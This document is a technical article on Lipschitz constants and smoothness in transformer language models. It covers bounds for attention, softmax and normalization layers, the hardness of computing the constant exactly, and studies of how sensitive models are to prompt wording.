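# Lipschitz bounds and the smoothness of language model representations

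## What does a Lipschitz constant say about a neural network?

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, moving the input by one unit from any starting point, in any direction, moves the output by at most three units. The constant is named after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea because a neural network is a function, and a small, well-chosen change to its input can sometimes change its output a great deal.

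### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and computes another, which becomes the input of the next layer. The vectors passed between layers are called activations. The most basic layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers (the weights), adds a fixed vector, and applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

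Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. As *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it, each token receives a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the tokens visible to it. A visible token gets a larger weight when its "key" vector is more similar to the receiving token's "query" vector. The softmax function turns these similarities into positive weights that sum to one. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. Normalization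 steps keep the vectors at a steady scale. One version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. A last matrix turns the final vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

Text is discrete, but everything after the embedding table is a function from vectors to vectors, the kind of function a Lipschitz constant describes.

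### The definition

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the standard definition. A function f is K-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

Any K that satisfies this condition is a Lipschitz bound. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), which equals the supremum of the ratio ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. A bound can be much larger than the constant. If a network's Lipschitz constant is 1, for example, 4 and 4,000,000 are both correct bounds.

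A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the length of a vector. For example, the function that adds up the coordinates of a vector with 4,096 entries has a constant of 64, the square root of 4,096, in the Euclidean norm. If we instead measure a change in the input by the largest change in any coordinate, the same function has a constant of 4,096, because every coordinate can move by one unit at once. If we measure it by the sum of the absolute changes, the constant is 1. From here on, we use the Euclidean norm unless otherwise stated.

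The constant also depends on the set of allowed inputs. The function x² has constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and constant 20 from 0 to 10. On the whole real line it has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without limit. Multiplying all outputs by ten multiplies the constant by ten. A large constant therefore does not necessarily mean erratic behaviour, and one has to compare it with the typical distances between inputs and between outputs.

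Being Lipschitz is a stronger condition than being continuous. The square root is continuous at 0, but moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output from 0 to 0.01, a ratio of 100. Smaller steps from 0 make the ratio arbitrarily large, so no constant K bounds it. Differentiability neither implies the Lipschitz property nor follows from it. The function x² has a derivative everywhere but no Lipschitz constant on the whole line. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1 even though it has a corner at 0 and no derivative there, and the same is true of ReLU.

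### The local constant and the Jacobian

Checking every pair of inputs is hopeless, so in practice people look at one input at a time. The tool is the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. A very small step v changes the output by approximately J(x)v. The greatest stretching at x is therefore the largest factor by which J(x) can lengthen a vector, which is its spectral norm, equal to its largest singular value. This is the local Lipschitz constant at x. (Some authors use "local" for the constant over a whole region, among them Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*.)

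If f is differentiable on an open convex set, then its Lipschitz constant on that set, Lip(f), equals the supremum of the local constants ‖J(x)‖ over the set. This is because the total change in the output along a straight line from x to y is the sum of many tiny changes, each no larger than the supremum times the length of its step. Convexity ensures that the whole line stays inside the set, as this argument requires.

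Jordan and Dimakis state the equality for any open set, but it can fail when the set is not convex. Take a function that equals 0 between 0 and 1, and equals 1 between 1.1 and 2. Its derivative is zero on both intervals, but inputs just either side of the gap are about 0.1 apart and their outputs are 1 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is 10. Their experiments are unaffected because they use cubes and balls, which are convex. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) include the convexity condition in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The condition matters for language models because token embeddings are isolated points with gaps between them. The largest Jacobian norm found at a thousand texts is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over any open convex region that contains them, but it does not limit how fast the output can change between them.

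Networks built from ReLUs have corners, but a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere (Rademacher's theorem), and taking the supremum over the differentiable points still gives the Lipschitz constant. Software can still compute the wrong derivative at a corner. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its derivative is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so it returns 2 at x = 0. They also prove that the weights that produce this error have measure zero among all possible weights, so a trained network is very unlikely to have it.

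### Combining the parts

Two rules carry bounds from layers to networks. For composition,

Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f),

since f stretches a distance by at most Lip(f) and g then stretches the result by at most Lip(g). For addition, Lip(f + g) ≤ Lip(f) + Lip(g), by the triangle inequality.

The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, and adding a fixed vector doesn't change it. For a plain ReLU network, the composition rule therefore bounds the constant by the product of the matrices' spectral norms. Other nonlinear functions add their own factors to the product. Luo and colleagues give 1/4 for the sigmoid, 1/2 for softmax and about 1.13 for GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that many transformers use. Qi and colleagues list GELU as 1-Lipschitz. Over 50 GELU layers, using 1 instead of 1.13 would make the product about 450 times smaller than the rule requires, so it would not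 be a proven bound.

A residual block computes x + φ(x), where φ is the attention or MLP layer, so by the addition rule its constant is at most 1 + Lip(φ). If every φ had constant 0.1, a stack of 100 blocks would have the bound 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The true constant can be smaller than the bound. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2 and its constant is 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5. Qi and colleagues write the rule as an equality and conclude that a residual block always expands distances, which is not true in general. The rules also need a finite constant for every part, and Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no finite constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

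### Why layer-by-layer bounds are loose

A network with two inputs is enough to show the problem. Its first matrix, W₁ = diag(2, 0.5), doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. After a ReLU, the second matrix, W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4.

W₁ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and after the ReLU, W₂ reverses both scalings. The output is (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)), which is ReLU itself, so the true constant is 1. The bound is four times too large because W₂ shrinks the direction that W₁ stretches most, and ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, cannot move the stretched component into the coordinate that W₂ stretches. If W₂ is instead diag(2, 0.5), both matrices stretch the first coordinate, so the true constant is 4 and the bound is exact. The spectral norms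 are the same in both networks, so any formula that uses only spectral norms gives both the same bound.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) show in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that this is generally the case. The product is exact only if every activation layer maps the most-stretched output direction of one matrix onto the input direction that the next matrix stretches most. When the layers are wide, the directions are random, and a single singular value dominates each matrix, misalignment makes the bound too large by a factor of about π at every activation layer. Five matrices have four activation layers between them, so the bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or nearly 100.

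They also trained small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, where a grid search over the input plane closely approximates the true constant. Their own tighter bound, SeqLip, takes neighbouring matrices in pairs.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

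From four layers to ten, the true sensitivity less than triples, while the product grows almost 600-fold. This overestimate weakens robustness guarantees. If a classifier's top score leads the runner-up by m, and that lead is a K-Lipschitz function of the input, then no change to the input smaller than m/K can alter the answer. When K is 1,100 times too large, as in the last row, this guaranteed radius is 1,100 times too small. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was about 36 million, and Scaman and Virmaux could not say how far this exceeds the true value.

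### Computing the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with two weight matrices. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows why Lipschitz constants are hard to compute, using a very simple network, a sum of ReLU units: f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x). The gradient at an input is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector you can make by adding up a subset of a₁, …, aₙ. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and the paper proves that deciding whether any of them has a sum at least as long as a given threshold is NP-complete, even though f is convex and easy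 to minimize.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in general. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, collect and extend the known results, which show that approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. The problem remains hard when the network takes only one input number. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that getting within about 5% of the constant is NP-hard in this case, using deep ReLU networks that fold the interval from 0 to 1 repeatedly, so that a depth proportional to n produces 2ⁿ straight pieces.

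These statements concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier. Jordan and Dimakis built an exact method, LipMIP, for norms other than the Euclidean one, and ran it on digit classifiers with 60 hidden neurons. It took 69 seconds on average, and they do not expect it to scale to large image classifiers or anything bigger. Its main use is to measure the error of faster methods. The product bound (with an extra factor to convert between norms) overestimated the exact value by 213% on the digit networks and by 997% on networks trained on synthetic data. Taking the largest gradient at randomly chosen inputs underestimated it by 42% and 33%, respectively.

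The exact Lipschitz constant of a language model can't be computed in practice. Published numbers are either proven upper bounds, which may be far too high, or sensitivities measured at particular inputs, which may be lower than the model's sensitivity at other inputs.

### The guarantee runs one way

A small Lipschitz constant ensures that nearby inputs have nearby activations, but distant inputs can have nearby activations too. A function that sends every input to the same point has constant 0, the smallest possible, and destroys all information about the input. ReLU has constant 1 and sends both −1 and −1,000 to 0. Luo and colleagues prove that this also happens with any matrix that has more columns than rows and whose rows are perpendicular to each other and of length one. Such a matrix has constant exactly 1, but two inputs that differ only in a direction perpendicular to all its rows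 have the same output, however far apart they are.

Ruling this out takes a second number. The co-Lipschitz constant is the largest c for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ c · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

If c is above zero, distinct inputs have distinct outputs, and inputs that are far apart cannot have arbitrarily close outputs. The Jacobian helps less here than it did for the upper limit, because a map can fold different inputs onto the same output without shrinking small distances. For example, |x| has slope 1 or −1 away from its corner, so it preserves small distances exactly there, but it sends 5 and −5 to the same output, so its co-Lipschitz constant is 0. The ReLU networks that fold an interval into 2ⁿ pieces send up to 2ⁿ different inputs to one output.

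A residual block x + φ(x) can guarantee that different inputs stay apart. If Lip(φ) is below 1, the output moves by at least (1 − Lip(φ)) times the distance the input moved, because φ can cancel only part of the change. Kim and colleagues use the same condition to build invertible attention blocks, which let one recover the input from the output. The guarantee weakens over many blocks. If Lip(φ) = 0.1 in every block, 100 blocks can stretch a distance by a factor of at most about 13,800 and shrink it to no less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its length. These bounds allow almost any arrangement of the activations, so one has to measure a trained model to find out which arrangement it has.

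## What counts as a nearby input for a language model?

Prompts are discrete, with none halfway between "film" and "movie", and every function on a finite set of prompts satisfies a Lipschitz condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, the set of possible prompts is finite, with about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of full length. It therefore has finitely many pairs, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among them.

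We can write down a Lipschitz bound without looking at the model. A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and two such lists are at most √2 apart in the Euclidean norm. Two different prompts differ by at least one token, so if we measure input distance by the number of changed tokens, √2 is a Lipschitz bound for every language model, including one that assigns an unrelated, random list of probabilities to each prompt. If we measure distance between embeddings, and the two closest prompts are r apart, the bound is √2/r. Knowing only that a model is Lipschitz on its prompts therefore tells us nothing about the model. We learn something only from the size of the constant, which depends on how we measure distance.

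### Three distances and three edits

The prompt "Review: the film was good. Is the review positive?" has 12 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. We can replace "film" with "movie", insert "not" before "good", or replace the colon with a dash. The table compares these edits by number of changed tokens, distance between embeddings, and meaning.

| Edit | Tokens changed | Embedding distance | Change in meaning | Correct answer |
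| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "film" to "movie" | 1 substitution | Usually small, since related words tend to have similar embeddings | Almost none | Still yes |
| Insert "not" | 1 insertion | Large if compared position by position, because 8 of 13 positions no longer match | Reversed | Now no |
| Colon to dash | 1 substitution | Depends on where training put two punctuation marks | None | Still yes |

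If distance is the number of tokens changed, all three edits are at distance 1, and a Lipschitz bound allows the same maximum change in output for each. No single constant can therefore guarantee robustness to formatting and still allow sensitivity to negation. Suppose a good model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the original prompt and 0.05 after "not" is inserted. Its constant must be at least 0.9 per token, which would also allow the dash to reverse the answer. A bound of 0.01 would rule that out, but it would force the model to give "yes" a probability of at least 0.94 for "the film was not good".

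Embedding distance doesn't reliably separate harmless edits from important ones, because the neighbourhoods of individual tokens are irregular. Distance between activations in later layers doesn't reliably separate them either. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, edited prompts in several ways and measured how far the activations moved. In Qwen1.5-4B, a small open model, typing errors moved them furthest, followed by stray spaces, changed capitals and extra punctuation. Replacing one to three words with equivalents moved them least. Formatting changes probably moved the activations further than synonyms did because they change how the text splits into tokens.

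Similarity of meaning is the distance most people have in mind when they want a model to be stable, and it sorts the three edits correctly, but it has no agreed formula. Researchers usually ask people or another language model whether two prompts are equivalent, which gives a yes or no instead of the numerical distance a Lipschitz ratio needs.

### Changing a small share of the tokens

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between two texts of equal length by the fraction of positions at which their tokens differ. They prove that for any tolerance ε there is a fraction δ such that, if two texts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of positions, the model's next-token probabilities for them are within ε of each other. This property, which they call continuity,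 holds for texts of any length because δ depends only on ε and the model.

The main assumption is compact positional encoding, which means that the vectors encoding a token's position must stay within a fixed bounded region, however long the text is. The common sinusoidal and rotary encodings qualify, but scaling attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length does not. The model's other functions must be continuous, so LayerNorm needs a small positive constant in its denominator, which it normally has.

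The proof works because attention is an average. Within a bounded region, each token's weight before normalization lies between two positive constants, c and C. If a fraction δ of n tokens changes, the changed tokens have a total weight of at most Cδn, and all the tokens together have at least cn, so the changed tokens' share of the average is at most (C/c)δ. For a single token, this share shrinks like 1/n. A change near the start of a text is harder to control because early positions average over only a few tokens. Pasten and colleagues show that the badly affected positions remain a small fraction of a long text, so the next layer's averaging makes their effect small. The last token has to be the same in both texts because its vector also reaches the output directly.

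This is weaker than a Lipschitz bound. The theorem guarantees some δ for every ε but gives no fixed rate between them, just as the square root is continuous at 0 without being Lipschitz there. δ may also be tiny, because attention weights are exponentials of similarity scores. If the scores range from −7 to 7, C/c is about 1.2 million. Two different texts of n tokens differ in at least a fraction 1/n of their positions, so if δ is one in a million, no two different texts of the same length are close enough for the theorem to apply unless they have at least a million tokens.

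Changing "the film is now good" to "the film is not good" replaces one token and keeps the length the same. If the surrounding text is long enough and the last token is the same, a transformer of this kind must give nearly the same next-token probabilities for both versions. A model may avoid this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning whose length grows with the input, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

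The sequences a model can learn are isolated from one another because the model is continuous. Pasten and colleagues say that a model eventually learns an infinite sequence if, after some point, the correct next token is always more probable than every other token by at least a fixed margin. Suppose a model eventually learns the sequence of all zeros. Then there is some δ > 0 such that any sequence differing from it in less than a fraction δ of positions produces almost the same probabilities, so the model predicts 0 there too. If that sequence contains infinitely many ones, the model makes infinitely many mistakes. The model therefore can't also learn a sequence with a 1 at every k-th position once k exceeds 1/δ, and no single model of this kind can learn all periodic sequences.

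The researchers tested continuity by asking models to complete a sequence of 190 zeros with zeros and ones. For each fraction of zeros they flipped, they made 100 versions, choosing the flips at random but never changing the last zero. One flip never changed the predicted next token in any model, and in nearly all the models, neither did nine flips, about 5% of the zeros. Sensitivity rose at larger fractions, and some smaller models, such as GPT-2, were more sensitive than larger ones. Flips near the end had the most effect, and flips near the start had almost none. Sensitivity increased markedly when the researchers switched the models to attention with logarithmic scaling, which the theorem excludes.

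This fits the theorem, but it's a mild test, because 0 is still a reasonable guess after 189 zeros and a single 1, and a prediction can stay the same while its probability falls a lot.

Their other test, like the inserted "not", makes a small edit that changes the right answer. They made two versions of each of 100 Python functions, differing by one token, so that only one version had a syntax error, such as "for" in place of "=". When asked whether the code compiles, Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer between versions in 21% of cases and phi-4 in none. Larger Gemma 3 models did better than smaller ones. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, both from 2025, gave the same answer to both versions in at least 20% of cases.

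These failures can't be attributed to continuity alone, because nobody has calculated δ for these models, and a model that is bad at finding syntax errors would produce the same results. Performance improves with model size and with reasoning, which suggests that lack of skill explains a good part of the failures.

### Inputs between the tokens

A transformer can process input vectors that are not in its embedding table. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) used this in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* to run trained models on inputs that no text can produce. They tested Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B without changing their weights.

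One of their extensions gives each token a duration by replacing ordinary attention's sum over tokens with an integral over time, in which each token occupies an interval. A duration of d multiplies the token's attention weight by d before normalization and makes the positions of later tokens fractional. When every duration is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary attention.

Gradually shortening the duration of the four "apple" tokens in the sentence "apple apple apple apple" changed Llama 3's most likely answer to how many fruits the sentence mentions from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 counting prompts, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have given if token duration had no effect. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B than in the other four models. Shortening "13" in "The sum of 24 and 13 is" made Llama 2 predict a first digit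 of 2 instead of 3, as if the second number had only one digit.

Marro and colleagues conclude that these models have a notion of a fraction of a token, which people lack. Much of the counting result has a simpler explanation. Four identical "apple" tokens of duration ½ carry the same total attention weight as two ordinary ones and span the same stretch of positions. They therefore affect later tokens in almost exactly the same way as two ordinary "apple" tokens, and pairs are common in the model's training data.

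The other extension replaces a token's embedding with a point on the straight line between two embeddings. When Marro and colleagues moved ★ from "apples" to "bananas" in the question "Are ★ red?", Llama 3's answer changed smoothly from yes to no. Its answer to whether ★ are a fruit stayed yes throughout. When asked for the most common colour of ★, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral output "green" near the middle, and Gemma 2 did so in part. The researchers interpreted this as knowledge of a fruit between the two. But "green" may just be an answer that suits both, since unripe bananas and some apples are green.

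They also measured how sharply the answers change, using 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions each. They left out pairs whose questions had different numbers of tokens. For each line, they divided the steepest slope of the answer's probability by the probability's total range. If the line has length 1, a steady change scores 1. The average scores ranged from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi-3, so most of the change happens in a short part of the line.

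Marro and colleagues call the steepest slope an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but their scores first need converting to slopes per unit of embedding distance. If the probability covers a range of 0.8, the score is 5 and the two embeddings are 0.5 apart, the slope is 0.8 × 5 / 0.5 = 8. This is a lower bound on the constant, since other lines may be steeper. Because the score is divided by the probability range, it is also large for questions where the answer barely changes.

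In 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point on the line was at least 0.05 higher than at both real words, or at least 0.05 lower than at both. The share was 10% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Llama 3. Testing a model only on real tokens can therefore miss behaviour between them that a Lipschitz constant over a continuous region of embeddings includes.

### Why accuracy under rewording is a different measurement

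The best-known evidence that language models are sensitive to small changes comes from benchmarks, where researchers reword or reformat a question and check whether the model still answers correctly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between worked examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more robust than the 8-billion-parameter one.

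In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one language model write about 20 versions of each of 1,500 problems and another discard versions whose answer had changed, then tested eight open models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in their original wording, but 38.2% in every wording. Across all models and benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one wording exceeded the share solved in every wording by an average of 74.7 percentage points. Adding versions can widen this gap but never narrow it, so the results for single edits are easier to interpret. Adding whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, and splitting the problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong.

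No human checked whether the rewordings preserved the answer. In one example, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which would be correct if the rewording had dropped a number.

The scoring method can also make a model look more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored Gemma-2 on science questions by the probabilities it gave the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Some of the earlier results probably reflect rigid scoring, though this can't explain the findings of Thakur and colleagues, who also used a language model as judge. Answers to individual questions can still vary when average accuracy is stable. When human raters checked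 answers across six benchmarks, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates.

None of these figures is even a rough Lipschitz constant in embedding space, because a Lipschitz constant is a ratio of output change to input distance, and a spread in accuracy has no input distance to divide by. Accuracy also records only whether an answer is right, not how far the output moved. In a two-way choice, the answer flips if the probability of the correct option falls from 0.501 to 0.499, but accuracy stays the same if it falls from 0.99 to 0.6. Not every flip comes from a near-tie, however. Thakur and colleagues found that rewording turned 18.5% of models' highest-confidence correct answers into wrong ones. Accuracy is also an average over many questions, in which gains and losses cancel, while a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair of inputs.

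Liu and Chu come closer by including the distance. If h₀ and h₁ are the activations for two equivalent prompts at some layer, and p is the probability of the correct next token, then for small steps

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≲ ‖∇ log p(h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The first factor on the right is the local Lipschitz constant of log p at h₀, because log p has a single output, so its Jacobian has one row, the gradient. Within each model family they tested, models whose right-hand side was larger on average across layers also tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

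Liu and Chu call the right-hand side an upper bound, but proving a bound requires the largest gradient anywhere on the line from h₀ to h₁, not just the one at h₀. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between activations for the same question in different templates grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Over a step that large, the gradient at h₀ may poorly predict the total change.

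## Is a transformer Lipschitz at all?

Some parts of a transformer have a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs, while others have one only if we limit the size of their inputs. The table uses the Euclidean norm, where R is the maximum allowed norm of an input vector and n is the number of tokens. LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and has a small constant ε in its denominator.

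| Part | Constant over all inputs | Constant when vectors have length at most R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix | Spectral norm | The same |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | About 1.13 | At most 1.13 |
| Squared ReLU | None | 2R |
| Gated unit | None | Grows in proportion to R |
| Softmax | 1/2 | At most 1/2 |
| LayerNorm, ε above 0 | At most the largest gain divided by √ε | The same |
| LayerNorm, ε equal to 0 | None | None |
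| Dot-product attention | None | Grows at most like R²√n |
| Top-k expert routing | None | None |

### Activation functions, softmax and normalization

GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than x. Its Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 because its slope peaks above 1, at x = √2, then falls toward 1. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound of 1.129 · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ for an MLP layer with a GELU between matrices W₁ and W₂. This bound holds on all inputs.

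Some newer MLP layers have no such bound. Squared ReLU has slope 2x for positive x. The gated units in Llama and many other recent models compute two linear functions of the input, apply a function that resembles ReLU to one, and multiply the two results coordinate by coordinate. Doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output, so the slope grows with the input.

A lot of earlier work assumed that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and one paper claimed 1/4. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the constant is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm. If the output probabilities are s₁, …, sₙ, the Jacobian has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on its diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same bound holds for the columns, and a standard inequality extends it to the Euclidean norm. The slope approaches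 1/2 when two scores are equal and all the others are far below them. With two scores of 0 and eight of −20, Nair finds a ratio of 0.49999995. Multiplying the scores by λ before the softmax multiplies the constant by λ.

Because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation σ, it magnifies small differences between vectors whose own coordinates are nearly equal to one another. In practice the divisor is √(σ² + ε), and with gains of 1 the local Lipschitz constant is 1/√(σ² + ε). If ε is 10⁻⁵, a typical value, this is about 1 at σ = 1 and about 316 at σ = 0. Ye and colleagues give a bound that is larger by a factor of the number of coordinates, so for a vector with 4,096 coordinates it is about 1.3 million instead of 316.

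If ε is 0, LayerNorm has no Lipschitz constant. When a nonzero vector's coordinates average zero, LayerNorm rescales the vector and its negative to the same fixed length, so their outputs stay the same distance apart however short the two vectors are. Limiting the size of the inputs doesn't help, because the slope is steepest near zero variance. RMSNorm, a simpler version that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, has the same problem near the zero vector.

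### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

Softmax has a small Lipschitz constant, and queries, keys and values are linear functions of the input. But attention multiplies these functions together. Each attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and the resulting weights multiply the values.

Kim and colleagues explain their proof using tokens that are single numbers x₁, …, xₙ. If the query, key and value weights are all 1, position i gives token j a weight Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). The output at position i is the weighted average m = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ.

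Suppose that we increase xᵢ slightly in its role as the query and hold the numbers being averaged fixed. The weight on token j then changes at the rate Pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − m), so tokens above the average gain weight and tokens below it lose weight. The average therefore moves at the rate Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − m)xⱼ, which is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. Since xᵢ is also one of the numbers being averaged, the full derivative has two more terms:

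∂(output i)/∂xᵢ = variance + Pᵢᵢxᵢ(xᵢ − m) + Pᵢᵢ.

If the three tokens are 0, R and −R, the query at the first position is 0, so all its scores are 0 and each token gets a weight of 1/3. The average is 0, the variance is 2R²/3, the middle term is 0 and the last term is 1/3. The derivative is therefore 2R²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 at R = 1, 67 at R = 10 and 6,667 at R = 100. No number K bounds the derivative for every R, so attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

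The same thing happens with a finite step. With R = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its attention weights from a third on each token to about 25% on itself, 66% on the token at 10 and 9% on the token at −10. Its output moves from 0 to about 5.8, about 58 times as far as the input moved.

Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vectors, to multiple attention heads (parallel copies of attention with separate weights) and to every p-norm. Adding constant vectors to the queries and keys doesn't restore a bound.

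The steep region is narrow, however. If the first token is 1 instead of 0 and R is still 10, over 99.9% of the weight is on the token at 10, and the derivative falls from 67 to about 0.009. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) prove a general version of this in *How Smooth Is Attention?* They multiply a fixed set of token vectors by a growing factor and show that the local Lipschitz constant settles at or below ‖V‖√n, where V is the value matrix, unless two or more tokens tie for the highest score at some position. Kim and colleagues' example is one of the exceptions, since a token at 0 gives every token the same score.

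### How normalization limits attention's inputs

Attention layers in a transformer receive vectors of limited size. Most current models normalize the residual stream before each attention layer, so they compute X + attention(norm(X)). Castin and colleagues point out that the normalized vectors lie on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on the normalization layer's learned parameters and the number of coordinates. In a GPT-2 model with 768 coordinates, gains of 1 and no offsets, the vectors have length √768, or about 27.7. They found this average length when they ran text through a randomly initialized GPT-2.

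For token vectors of length at most R, they prove that unmasked attention, in which every position sees every token, satisfies

Lip ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^(1/2),

where A is the product of the key and query matrices, divided by the usual scaling factor. If ‖A‖, ‖V‖ and R are all 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. It grows like the square root of n.

The square root comes from measuring all positions together. Suppose every position puts all its attention weight on the same token. If that token moves by one unit, all n outputs can move by one unit each, and the combined change has Euclidean length √n.

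No general bound can grow more slowly than √n at practical lengths. If V is the identity matrix, the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for any n up to 1 + exp(2R²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. Castin and colleagues estimate that R²γ is between about 100 and 1,000 in GPT-2 and in BERT, which reads text in both directions. Even at 100, the limit on n is above 10⁸⁶. But √n growth is a worst case. When all tokens are identical and V is the identity, the local constant is 1 at any length, and on ordinary text they mostly measured growth close to n^(1/4).

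For extremely long inputs they use a mean-field analysis, which treats the tokens as a probability distribution instead of a list. This gives a bound that doesn't depend on n:

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²).

When the three quantities are 1, the mean-field bound is about 30, which is smaller than the square-root bound for 59 or more tokens. At realistic vector lengths, the mean-field bound is much larger. With R² = 768 and the other norms still 1, it is about 10⁶⁷⁰, while the square-root bound for 100 tokens is about 26,600. A much better formula is unlikely, because Castin and colleagues constructed inputs whose local constant grows exponentially in R². These inputs have one token at one point and an enormous number of identical tokens at another.

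### Masked attention and later bounds

Models that generate text use masked attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Castin and colleagues prove the same square-root growth for masked attention, with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1. When the norms and the radius are all 1, the bound is about 25 at 100 tokens and 245 at 10,000. The same inequality can be proved without a mask, so the mask isn't the reason these numbers are smaller.

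Their mean-field bound for masked attention is slightly too small, however. When A is zero and V is the identity, each position outputs the plain average of the tokens it can see, and the formula gives a bound of 1. But with two tokens, moving the first by one unit moves the first output by 1 and the second by 1/2, a combined change of √1.25, or about 1.12. Hardy's inequality gives a correct bound, because it implies that replacing a sequence with its running averages at most doubles its Euclidean length. The corrected bound has larger constants but still doesn't depend on n.

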